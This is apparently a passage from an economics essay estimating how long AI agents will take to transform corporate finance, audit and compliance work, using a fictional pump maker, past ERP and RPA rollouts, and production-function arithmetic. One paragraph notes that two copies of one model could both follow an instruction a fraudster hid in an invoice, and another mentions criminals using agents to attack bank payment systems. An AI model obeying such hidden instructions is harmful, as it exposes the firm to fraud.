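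How much time agents could save depends on how much of a project they can speed up. If a project lasts T months, and agents do a share f of the work s times faster, the new duration is

T × (1 − f + f/s)

Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, integration and taking responsibility for the result. He puts building at perhaps a third of the work. If agents did a third of the work of an ERP installation ten times as fast, the average 21-month installation would still take 14.7 months. Agents a hundred times as fast would save less than three weeks more. Setting up, installing and customising the system took 60% of a typical ERP budget, and if agents did 60% of the work ten times as fast, the installation would take 9.7 months. But 60% is probably too high an estimate of the work agents could speed up, because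 the consultants presumably spent some of that money getting departments to agree on processes.

Agents could recover more of the unwritten knowledge than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Ten years of ledger entries and emails would show how Marlow's clerk treated each contractor, and an agent could read them all in an afternoon. But managers would still have to decide which of the three sites should give up their cost codes, and those sites may resist.

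Evidence from 2026 shows that agents can build software for long stretches. In May, Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in computing fees. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, objected that the "single prompt" behind it ran to many thousands of lines, that simple operating systems written by students are easy to find online, and that Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs. They still counted the result as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work alone for very long periods. The prompt's length is the most relevant detail for an ERP project, because the prompt was a specification, and Marlow could write an equivalent one only after purchasing, maintenance and finance had agreed on what they wanted.

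There is less evidence about whole projects. Most of the SAP migrations in ISG's 2026 study ran late and over budget, and most of the finance leaders in Gartner's March 2026 survey found AI implementation slower than expected. Neither result suggests a general speed-up. But many of those projects will have started before agents could do much of the work, and neither study separates projects that used agents from those that didn't. A fair test would compare similar migrations with and without agents. ISG also found that weak governance causes more delay than technical problems, which suggests that the saving would be closer to Narayanan's figure of one third than to 60%.

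### One purchase for many uses

A firm bought ERP in modules and had to program each software robot for its own process. A general AI system can draft accruals, read contracts and write a report for the board under a single contract, so a firm may need to go through the slow process of choosing and buying only once. The firm also avoids the cost of developing the system. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that most potential uses of computer vision, software that interprets images, weren't worthwhile if the firm had to build the model itself.

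The saving stops once the contract is signed. Chatterji and colleagues conclude from the ChatGPT Enterprise records that adoption is "only the beginning of deployment", because firms are still learning where the tool belongs in their work. In the S&P 500 study, adoption more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. It rose very quickly among technology firms and slowly, though at an increasing pace, among the rest. Marlow would also have to test each use separately. If it had 30 uses and tried each for three monthly closes, testing them one after another would take seven and a half years. Testing ten at a time would take nine months, if the supervisors could watch ten trials at once.

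How much testing a general system needs depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy may always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or may fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, and that the agent benchmarks his team examined don't distinguish the two. At Marlow, an agent of the first type could take 70 of each month's 100 bank discrepancies and leave the other 30 to the clerks, but someone would have to check all 100 if the agent were of the second type.

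His team therefore scored agents on consistency, how well they handle small changes, whether they detect their own failures, and how much damage those failures do. Among models released over roughly the two years to mid-2026, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: general-purpose, automated, and used where the stakes are high. Posting to a listed company's ledger is high-stakes work, so Marlow would have to narrow the agent's job or keep a person involved. That would change if reliability caught up with accuracy, and two years of slow improvement are weak evidence that it won't.

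### Firms that start with AI

Old firms may not need to change if new ones replace them. Second Thoughts mentions start-ups that outcompete slower rivals, and there is some evidence for this from the computer era. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, used US Census data to follow firms by the year they first employed someone. Between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost about a million. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later held 42.4% of payroll employment.

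Computers didn't necessarily cause this turnover, since firms start and close in every period. Industries more exposed to automation lost more jobs at older firms in the early 1980s, but the estimated later gain at newer firms is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Even if every new firm had been built around computers and no old firm had changed, computer-based firms would have accounted for less than half of employment after twenty years.

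AI may speed up the shift of jobs to newer firms. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which business applications and registrations rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI can do much of a founder's work, though many of these never lead to a hire. If the newer firms of 1998 had employed 20% more people and the older ones the same number, the newer firms' share of jobs would have been about 47% instead of 42%. In job flows up to the first quarter of 2026, Esposito and Zhang found no link between an industry's exposure to language models and jobs at either new or existing workplaces. Their model predicts no visible link this early, but they note that the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

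A rival with an automated back office would also have only a small advantage over Marlow. If Marlow sells $1 billion of pumps a year, its $20 million back office costs 2% of sales, so eliminating that cost would let a rival cut its prices by at most 2%.

The advantage is much larger for firms that sell accounting itself. A new accounting firm built around agents could offer to close Marlow's books for far less than the department costs, much as the service bureaus Attewell describes ran other firms' payrolls. Marlow would get the benefit without learning to run the technology, but its officers would still have to certify the quarterly reports, so they would need to understand the provider's controls. A private company has no such reports to certify and could switch sooner, so fast change is most likely at smaller private firms.

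### Access without new hardware

Computers took about fifteen years to become cheap enough for spreadsheets to be widely used, and ERP systems needed new machines. By contrast, staff can use a new AI model in a browser the day it is released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose AI has spread faster among American adults than the personal computer or the internet did at the same point after their first mass-market products.

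Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a 2025 guide, published in AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". They say ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had only about 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that comparisons with the personal computer ignore its high price and how many hours people spend using each technology. They conclude that instant access removed one of many steps in diffusion and probably sped it up only slightly.

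For the back office, how much access matters depends on which technology AI is compared with. Cloud access would have removed most of the delay in adopting spreadsheets but little of the delay in adopting ERP, because hardware was a small part of an ERP project.

Firms have also already paid for some of the technology and staff they need to use AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used job advertisements to test whether adopting one technology makes the next one easier to adopt. He compared firms that faced different levels of pressure to allow remote work during the pandemic, based on what other employers in their labour markets offered. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of remote jobs a firm advertised in 2021–22 led to a 0.4-point rise in the share of its advertisements that mentioned generative AI in 2023–24. The effect was especially strong in information-heavy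 sectors, including finance. Schubert suggests that remote work led firms to invest in cloud systems, data and technical staff that they could reuse for AI.

His measure misses staff who use a chatbot but weren't hired to do so. Still, the result suggests that the lags seen with ERP and RPA overstate how long firms that have since digitised their records will take to adopt AI. It also implies that firms that put off earlier investments, such as the finance departments that planned to buy software robots before they had digital invoices, will be late again.

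### Two centuries of shorter lags

Adoption lags have been getting shorter for a long time, so averages from past technologies may overstate future lags. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention on average, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones throughout the period, so the trend began long before computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extends the work to 31 technologies and finds that the average lag fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

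Economists in this tradition measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, however few people use it at first. They infer the date from the shape of the country's usage curve. A simplified version of the equation that Fink and colleagues describe is

log of use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the date, τ is the year of invention, D is the lag, and a, b and c are constants that the researchers estimate. The last term grows quickly, then flattens, with a slope of c/(t − τ − D). Twenty years after the invention, that slope is c/20 in a country that started immediately and c/10 in one that started ten years late, so a steep rise in use at that point is a sign of a late start. The constant a mainly reflects how intensively the country uses the technology once it has arrived, which can be very little even if the lag is short.

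Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found that adoption lags in poor countries had moved closer to those in rich ones, while the gap in long-run use had widened. Fink and colleagues estimated that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although the gap is starting to close for technologies invented after 2000. Countries differ from finance departments, but the pattern resembles the assimilation gap in the back office.

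The fall to 15 years probably also overstates the trend. A technology invented in 2005 can appear in today's data only if it reached the country within about twenty years, so the data include slow technologies from 1900 but not recent ones that will take forty years. The trend is good evidence that AI tools will reach offices quickly, as they already have, but much weaker evidence about how soon departments will rely on them for most of their work.

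### An AI accountant that arrives tomorrow

The comparison is easier if we assume the technology has no shortcomings. Suppose that from tomorrow Marlow can rent an AI that does everything a senior accountant does on a computer, just as reliably and for a small fraction of the salary. It reads email, works in Marlow's existing programs, investigates differences, posts entries and explains them. It can't inspect a machine or sign a certificate. The table lists the delays from the ERP and RPA cases and what would happen to each with this AI.

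| Delay | Where it arose | With the AI accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring software or writing rules | ERP and RPA | Mostly vanishes, because the AI uses the programs Marlow already has |
| Failures after a program update | RPA | Vanishes, because the AI notices the new screen as a clerk would |
| Exceptions and judgement | RPA | Vanishes unless the missing fact isn't on any computer |
| Different practices at each site | ERP and RPA | Mostly vanishes, because the AI can follow three sets of codes |
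| Habits in other departments | ERP | Shrinks, because the AI can chase the maintenance supervisor, who still has to answer |
| Deciding to buy | ERP | Remains, though a cheap trial could shorten it |
| Contracts and access to systems | ERP | Remains |
| Showing that the controls work | ERP and RPA | Remains |
| Separating duties | RPA | Remains in a new form |

Scientific-Atlanta's ERP project gives a rough idea of the time involved. At the average pace, its benefits would have come 59 to 70 months after the decision to buy. Installing the system and waiting for results took the last 28 of those months. With the AI accountant, those 28 months would shrink to perhaps three monthly closes in which the AI and the clerks work side by side. The total would be 34 to 45 months, and most of that time would pass before the firm signed a contract.

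The wait before purchase is also the period that would vary most. A board had to commit millions of dollars to ERP before it could see a result, but Marlow's controller could test the AI this week, without changing the ledger, by giving it last year's records and comparing its March close with the real one. If that cut the wait to six months, the whole process would take 16 months, including the seven that Scientific-Atlanta needed between purchase and installation. Competitors' results would add pressure to buy, as would an outside accounting firm offering the same service.

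Unlike RPA, advanced AI raises the question of whether two copies of one model can separate duties as two people do. Marlow could let one copy add suppliers and another pay them. Splitting these duties between two clerks protects the firm because a dishonest clerk would have to recruit the other. But two copies of one model might both accept the same forged invoice, or both follow an instruction that a fraudster had hidden in it. An auditor could reasonably refuse to treat them as two people, and Marlow might then need a different model or a person for one of the duties.

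Jobs could change more slowly than the close. If Marlow reduced its staff only by not replacing people who left, and 9% left each year, as is typical of bookkeeping clerks, it would take more than seven years to halve the department. Managers could instead dismiss people at once, so the delay depends on their choice.

Someone persuaded by Narayanan would object that the example assumes away most of the dispute. He lists reliability, integration, unwritten knowledge and regulation as barriers that the next model release won't remove, and the imagined AI has overcome the first two and much of the third. That is a fair objection to using the example as a forecast, but the example still shows where the electricity comparison is weakest. Unlike electric power in an old factory, an AI that did an accountant's whole job would save most of the salary before anyone redesigned anything. The back office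 would get this first and probably largest saving within months or a few years, though later gains, such as accounts that are always up to date instead of closed once a month, might well take decades.

Earlier office software is a fair guide to AI that helps with parts of a job, but mostly a poor guide to AI that can do the whole job reliably. Even for such AI, it would still be a fair guide to the delays that come from making decisions, providing proof and keeping duties separate.

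### Observations that would count for each side

Some popular evidence does little to settle the question. Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage its own measure: benchmarks for methods, trials of professionals with and without a tool for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation. A benchmark score therefore can't show that firms have adapted. The 2025 guide likewise tells readers not to take a disappointing model as support for its view or a breakthrough as refutation. Sarma and colleagues report that those who expect rapid diffusion are mainly concerned with what happens after highly capable systems emerge, so slow adoption of the chatbots of 2024 doesn't refute their view either.

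Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is hard to test soon because it covers decades. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems develop better AI systems. Back offices allow some earlier tests:

- **Migration times.** Many firms will be migrating to S/4HANA with the help of agents as SAP's December 2027 deadline approaches. If comparable projects that start in 2027 still take well over a year, the comparison with past software gains support. If they take less than ten months, agents are speeding up more than the building.
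- **Scaled use.** A stall near the 29% of finance departments that told KPMG they were scaling generative AI would repeat the RPA pattern, while a steady rise in work done without full human checking would break it.
- **New accounting firms.** If firms built around agents close the books for several times as many clients per accountant as established firms do, and keep those clients through an audit, old processes are no longer setting the pace.
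- **Reliability.** If agents start to fail only on kinds of task that staff can identify in advance, Marlow can hand over the rest, and the main technical argument for slow adoption weakens.

Announcements of job cuts are poor evidence for either side. Narayanan says that in every case he and his colleagues examined of layoffs attributed to AI, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. Better evidence would be a profitable company whose finance department shrank while it closed its books faster and its auditors found no more errors than before.

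## Whether a slow back office holds back the rest of the economy

Premise 4 of the argument from slow back offices is that delays in finance, audit and compliance hold back the wider economy. These departments employ about one in forty American workers, and only some of their work holds up other firms and departments. For example, a late loan approval can stop a firm from building a factory, but late accounts seldom interrupt production.

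### The size of the back office

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the number of jobs and the average pay in about 830 occupations in May 2025. Seven of these occupations cover most back-office work.

| Occupation | Jobs | Average pay | Share of all US wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1,449,500 | $94,750 | 1.27% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,373,680 | $53,560 | 0.68% |
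| Compliance officers | 417,070 | $88,400 | 0.34% |
| Billing and posting clerks | 404,060 | $51,070 | 0.19% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 153,140 | $59,630 | 0.08% |
| Financial examiners | 67,830 | $106,240 | 0.07% |
| Budget analysts | 47,160 | $96,370 | 0.04% |
| Total | 3,912,440 | $73,900 | 2.7% |

The seven occupations account for 2.5% of jobs and 2.7% of wages. Adding all 841,710 financial managers raises the shares to 3.1% and 4.1%, but some of those managers run bank branches or investment teams. The survey excludes self-employed people, so it misses many independent bookkeepers. Wages are also only part of national income, so the back office's share of the economy is smaller than its share of wages.

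Managers, business and financial specialists, computer staff and administrative staff in the United States hold 44.7 million jobs, or 29% of the total, and earn 38% of all wages. The back office accounts for about 9% of those office jobs and isn't typical of the rest. The country has 3.3 million secretaries and administrative assistants, 2.6 million customer service representatives and 1.7 million software developers, and few of them produce records that an outside auditor will test. They share the back office's untidy processes and reliance on unwritten knowledge, so they may also adopt AI slowly, but they may not face the delays that come from audits and certification.

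Back-office workers are also spread thinly across the economy. Based on figures from CPA Trendlines, accounting firms employ less than a quarter of the country's accountants and auditors. Most of the rest work for organisations that make or sell something else, as Marlow's accountants do.

### Output when one task stays slow

A small department could still hold back a large economy if nothing else could replace its work. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

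Y = [s₁·x₁^r + s₂·x₂^r + … + sₙ·xₙ^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output as a multiple of today's. The economy has n tasks. For task i, xᵢ is the amount that people and machines do, also as a multiple of today's, and sᵢ is the task's share of total cost today. The shares add up to 1, so Y is 1 if no task changes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% more expensive relative to another, firms use about 5% less of it relative to the other.

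In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, so that every task is essential and a slow one limits the total. They call such tasks weak links. They also cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour. This makes 0.5 a reasonable value to try for σ, although capital and labour are much broader categories than bookkeeping and pump assembly.

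When σ is 0.5, r is −1. Suppose AI makes every task ten times as productive except for a slow group with cost share s, and the workers and machines on each task stay where they are. The function becomes

Y = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/10)

If the other tasks become ten times as productive and the slow tasks make up 5% of costs, output rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.095), or about 6.9 times today's level. If the slow tasks make up 20%, it rises to 1/(0.20 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times. With no slow tasks, it would rise tenfold. Even if the other tasks became infinitely productive, output could rise only to 1 divided by the slow tasks' share of costs, which is 20 times today's level at 5% and five times at 20%.

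If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, σ is zero and the function reduces to

Y = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If production needs every task in fixed proportions, output doesn't rise while the slow task stays at its old level, even if that task makes up a thousandth of costs. A pump needs one motor and one casing, for example, so a factory with ten times as many motors can't make more pumps without more casings.

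A real firm would not leave its motor builders idle, however. It would move some of them to casings. Suppose tasks need only labour and anyone can do any task. With σ at zero, every task has to grow by the same multiple, Y. The slow task then needs s × Y of today's workforce and the faster tasks need (1 − s) × Y/10. Together they have to use exactly the workers available:

s × Y + (1 − s) × Y/10 = 1, so Y = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/10)

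This is the same formula that applied when σ was 0.5 and no workers moved, so with a slow 5%, output can again rise to 6.9 times its original level. But the slow task now employs 34% of all workers instead of 5%. If σ is 0.5 and workers can move, the best allocation puts 14% of them in the slow task and gives Y = 1/(s + (1 − s)/√10)², or 8.1 times the original level.

The table applies the same formulas to four slow shares, from the back office's share of wages to the share for all office work. Each entry is output as a multiple of today's.

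| Slow share | σ = 0, nobody moves | σ = 0, workers move | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 38% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Pump assemblers can't become auditors in a month, so the columns in which nobody moves better describe the first year or two, and the others the long run. An elasticity of zero is also too pessimistic for a whole country. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, an economy made up of firms that can't substitute between their own tasks at all still has an elasticity between zero and one. The economy can therefore adjust somewhat even if Marlow can't replace a missing audit with more pumps.

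A slow back office reduces output more when the other tasks have improved more. If the other tasks all become 20% more productive and the back office doesn't improve, output rises by 19.4% instead of 20% when σ is 0.5. If they become ten times as productive, output is a fifth lower than it would be if the back office had improved as much. Premise 4 therefore matters little for forecasts of a modest rise in output over the next few years, but a good deal for forecasts of a tenfold rise.

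### Slow growth or an explosion

Computers have improved enormously, but their users' productivity has risen far less because slower tasks limited the gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

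Jones and Tonetti tested how much of past growth depended on moving more tasks from people to machines. They estimated which tasks American businesses had automated by each date, then calculated what would have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950 while machines and workers kept improving. About 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, which is output growth that extra capital and labour don't explain, would have disappeared by 2023, because the tasks people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

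This supports premise 4 in its broadest form, since it implies that an economy mostly stops growing when it stops adopting new technology. It is weak evidence about the back office, because the calculation freezes every task in private business at once. The estimate is also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic", and the paper is a preliminary draft.

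In their simulations of the future, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until incomes become infinite around 2060, at which point the model is no longer a usable description. Growth explodes this way only after machines take over the last weak links.

Critics of Jones's scenarios mostly dispute how soon automation will speed up growth. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario and predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

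Even a tiny permanent bottleneck would eventually limit explosive growth, but the back office would set that limit too high to affect any forecast for the next decade. If the back office stayed exactly as it is while every other task became infinitely productive, output would level off at about 37 times today's (1/0.027), assuming σ is 0.5 and no workers move between tasks. If machines took over nine-tenths of back-office work and people kept only the checks and signatures that the law requires, the limit would be about 370 times today's output.

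### Evidence from past employment

The function also gives a way to check whether the back office has been a bottleneck so far. In the examples where workers could move, a growing share of them moved to the slow task. But bookkeeping clerks' share of American workers more than halved between 1983 and 2025. With σ below 1, this suggests that software raised the clerks' productivity faster than productivity rose in general.

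However, accountants and auditors kept roughly the same share, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, faster than the average occupation. Demand for outside help has grown too. FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2025) shows that accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll firms had 767,800 jobs in 1987 and 1,315,900 in 2024, a rise of 71%. Total employment grew 62% over the longer period from 1983 to 2025. If any part of the back office is becoming a weak link, it is probably the judgement and review that accountants do. But new regulation would produce the same pattern, so these figures are not conclusive.

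### Accounts that come afterwards and approvals that come first

In the production function, output at any moment requires every task to be done at that moment. Much back-office work doesn't fit that assumption because it describes what a firm has already done. Marlow's staff close the March accounts in April, after the March pumps have left the factory. If the auditors took twelve weeks over the annual accounts instead of six, the assembly line would run as before. Laboratory chemists don't wait for last year's audit before starting an experiment either.

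Late accounts do lead to worse decisions. Marlow's managers would take longer to notice that one site was overspending on repairs, and its lenders would rely on older figures. But the resulting losses are far smaller than those from a stopped factory.

Approvals are different because someone else's work can't start until they arrive. A bank's staff must approve a loan before Marlow can spend it, and compliance staff must check a new customer before the bank opens an account. If Marlow designed a pump for hospitals, a regulator might have to clear it before the first sale. Such approvals come close to the case where σ is zero, because the law or the contract doesn't let the firm do more of something else instead.

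Suppose Marlow wants a new production line. The bank takes 8 weeks to approve the loan, and builders take 40 weeks to install the line, so the project takes 48 weeks. If AI and better machinery cut the installation to 4 weeks, the project takes 12 weeks. The installation is then ten times as fast, but the whole project is only four times as fast because the loan approval still takes 8 weeks. The approval's share of the total time rises from a sixth to two-thirds.

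Whether a slow bank holds back the economy depends on how many applications it can handle. Suppose a bank takes eight weeks to review a loan application for a new production line. If it can review any number at once, each project starts eight weeks late, but firms build as many lines a year as they otherwise would. The wait delays output once and doesn't reduce its growth. If the bank's staff can review only 100 applications a week and firms that use AI to plan projects start sending 300, the backlog grows by 200 a week, and firms can build at most 100 new lines a week however quickly the builders work.

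Firms waiting for a bank loan can sometimes borrow elsewhere or spend their own cash. The bank also has a strong reason to speed up, because it earns nothing on loans it hasn't made. A regulator that clears medical products has no competitor and loses no income when applicants wait, so clearance is more likely than lending to remain a bottleneck.

Few people do this kind of work. The Bureau counted 417,070 compliance officers and 274,330 loan officers in May 2025, together about 0.4% of jobs, and many compliance officers mainly monitor past activity instead of approving new activity. Yet a shortage of these workers could do more harm than a shortage of bookkeepers, who are about twice as numerous. Premise 4 is therefore mostly false for the monthly close and the annual audit, but it can be true for approvals when applications increase faster than staff can review them.

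### Which forecasts a slow back office delays

Some forecasts about AI depend on what back offices do, and others hardly do.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Effect of slow finance, audit and compliance departments |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do a stated task | A developer trains a good enough model | Almost none |
| AI speeds up AI research | Laboratories use their own agents | Almost none, apart from funding |
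| The close gets cheaper and departments shrink | Firms give agents most of the work | Large |
| National output rises by a few per cent | Many industries use AI routinely | Small, except where approvals come first |
| National output rises tenfold | Machines take over nearly every task | Large if the back office still hasn't changed |

The best public evidence on the second row comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. The company estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the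 rise may come from better delegation.

The median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, though running time is weak evidence of the quality of the work. Asked a hypothetical question, the median of 101 respondents said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months.

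OpenAI's researchers evidently didn't need the company's lawyers and accountants to catch up before they could use AI agents heavily. They can give an agent an experiment without showing an auditor or anyone else outside the company how they checked it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the legal, finance and recruiting departments began doing most of their AI work through its coding agent, Codex, only around April 2026, later than most of their colleagues, though they then switched much faster. By June, median use among researchers was 56 times its November 2025 level, compared with 13 times in the legal department. OpenAI makes the agent and has an incentive to promote it, so its finance department is a poor guide to how fast others will switch.

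Outside assessments also suggest that AI is speeding up research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Rundown AI, METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, although it had no controlled experiment and Anthropic had redacted much of the most informative evidence. A separate METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

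AI laboratories have slow tasks of their own, but these are difficult programming and research judgement rather than approvals by a finance department, and better models may improve at them. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers the company interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement about what to study. By the same weak-link arithmetic, if agents can't speed up a fifth of the hours in a project, the project can't go more than five times as fast.

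Some delay comes from controls that laboratories impose on themselves. OpenAI reported that work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, which it attributed partly to new hires and partly to the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also restricted its systems' internet access. Such rules could slow AI research considerably, but a forecaster would learn nothing about them from how long Marlow takes to automate its accruals.

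Slow back offices could still limit AI laboratories' funding. Investors and lenders want audited accounts before they pay for data centres, and customers who adopt agents slowly bring in less revenue to spend on research. The loss of revenue is limited because finance, audit and compliance staff earn 2.7% of American wages. Slow adoption across all office work, which accounts for 38% of wages, would reduce a laboratory's income much more.

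Slow institutions don't delay harm from AI the way they delay its benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner, because someone who breaks one link can damage the whole chain. His examples are attacks on the financial system and on a virology laboratory. A criminal who uses an AI agent to attack a bank's payment system needs nobody's approval, while the bank may have to test and document its defensive agent before switching it on.

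## How much to lengthen a forecast

The evidence from finance, audit and compliance supports a lag of roughly two to twelve years between when AI can do most of these departments' work and when large firms need far fewer hours for it. This lag lengthens forecasts of national output by much less, between three and seventeen weeks if only these departments are slow, and between nine months and four and a half years if all office work is equally slow. Many published forecasts already include a lag of this kind, so adding another to them would count the same delay twice.

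### Adding a lag to a capability date

The basic calculation is an addition:

impact date = capability date + lag

Suppose the lag between capability and impact is eight years. Someone who expects the capability in two years should expect the impact in ten, five times as long. Someone who expects the capability in twenty years should expect the impact in twenty-eight, only 1.4 times as long. If the first person concluded that institutions make everything take five times as long, and the second person used that factor, the second person would forecast the impact in a hundred years.

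The lag should be added to the forecast because the steps that make it up take the same time whenever the technology arrives. Marlow Pumps would run an agent alongside its clerks for three monthly closes whether the agent arrived in 2028 or in 2048. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, derives a fixed lag between leading economies and the rest from a model driven only by the falling cost of automation. As a simplified example, if the cost of automating a task halves every year and Marlow will pay only a quarter of what a richer firm will pay, Marlow automates the task two years after the richer firm, whatever the year. If the cost halved every six months, the delay would be one year.

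The lag may still be shorter for a capability that is twenty years away, because firms will have longer to digitise their records and agree on common processes.

Forecasters who work with probabilities should also add averages rather than medians, because the medians of two waits usually don't add up to the median of the total. Suppose a forecaster thinks the capability has the same chance of arriving in each remaining year, with an average wait of ten years, and has the same view of the lag. The median wait is then 6.9 years for each. The two medians add up to 13.9 years, but the median of the total is 16.8 years, because a long wait for either one is enough to make the total long.

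### From office software to a number of years

The estimate takes five steps:

1. Choose the impact and the threshold that counts as reaching it.
2. Take a range of lags from the earlier technologies.
3. Subtract the preparation that firms have already done.
4. Remove the delays that AI itself may shorten.
5. Weight the result by the share of the economy affected.

The threshold for what counts as an impact can matter more than everything that follows. According to Conversable Economist, computers and the internet apparently never changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy, about 2% a year. A forecaster who counted only a lasting departure from that trend would conclude that computers have had no impact yet. A temporary rise in growth is an easier threshold to meet. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts growth in US output per hour at about 1.5% a year in the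 2010s, roughly half the rate of the 1995–2004 boom. The rise should also last several years, since Syverson thinks the large swing during the pandemic was mostly a measurement problem.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas recommend choosing a level of income before a growth rate. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7% a year, which sounds modest for such a large change. If a lag keeps growth at 2% for the first five years, growth has to average 6.1% over the other ten to reach the same level. Someone who adds five years to a growth forecast therefore has to decide whether the economy catches up later or stays poorer than the original forecast implied.

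In the worked example, the impact is a one-quarter cut in the hours that finance, audit and compliance staff need for today's volume of work, and the threshold is that half of large US firms have achieved it. The assumed capability date, when agents can do most of that work to the required standard, is January 2028. A threshold based on jobs would take longer to reach, because firms that shrank only by not replacing the 9% of staff who leave each year would need about three years to reduce their staff by a quarter (0.91³ ≈ 0.75).

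Three of the four technologies compared earlier give a starting range of four to about thirteen years for adoption to reach 50%. After 3.3 years of generative AI, 29% of large firms' finance departments said they were scaling it, so the low case assumes that half will be scaling it after four years. Half the finance professionals in large firms had taken up spreadsheets in under eleven years, and probably several fewer, so the middle case assumes eight. The spreadsheet figure measures first use, and routine use may have taken longer. After eleven years, 34% of SAP's customers had completed the move to S/4HANA. If completions follow the pace of recent deployments, half will have finished after about thirteen years, which is the high case.

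Robotic process automation (RPA) can't be used to estimate the lag because its growth stalled before it reached the threshold, when 13% of organisations had more than 50 automations. A forecaster who thinks AI agents might stall in the same way should give that possibility its own probability, because a longer lag doesn't account for a technology that never reaches the threshold.

By 2028 many firms will already have AI contracts, usage policies and digital records. Scientific-Atlanta spent at least two years deciding before it bought an ERP system, so the middle case subtracts two years for firms that have passed this stage. The low case subtracts only one year because its four-year figure already reflects the advantage of firms that had cloud systems and digital records. The high case also subtracts one, assuming that pilots with weaker models teach a firm little about agents that post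 to the ledger.

AI might also shorten installation. In the earlier example of a perfect AI accountant, 28 months of installing and waiting for results shrank to about three, a saving of about two years. The low and middle cases assume half that saving. The high case assumes none, in line with Narayanan and Kapoor's view in the AI as Normal Technology guide that greater capability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion.

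| Step | Low | Middle | High | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability date | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2028 | Assumed |
| Starting lag, in years | 4 | 8 | 13 | Assumed, from generative AI, spreadsheets and S/4HANA |
| Preparation already done | −1 | −2 | −1 | Assumed |
| Delays that AI shortens | −1 | −1 | 0 | Assumed |
| Remaining lag, in years | 2 | 5 | 12 | Calculated |
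| Half of large firms pass the threshold | January 2030 | January 2033 | January 2040 | Calculated |
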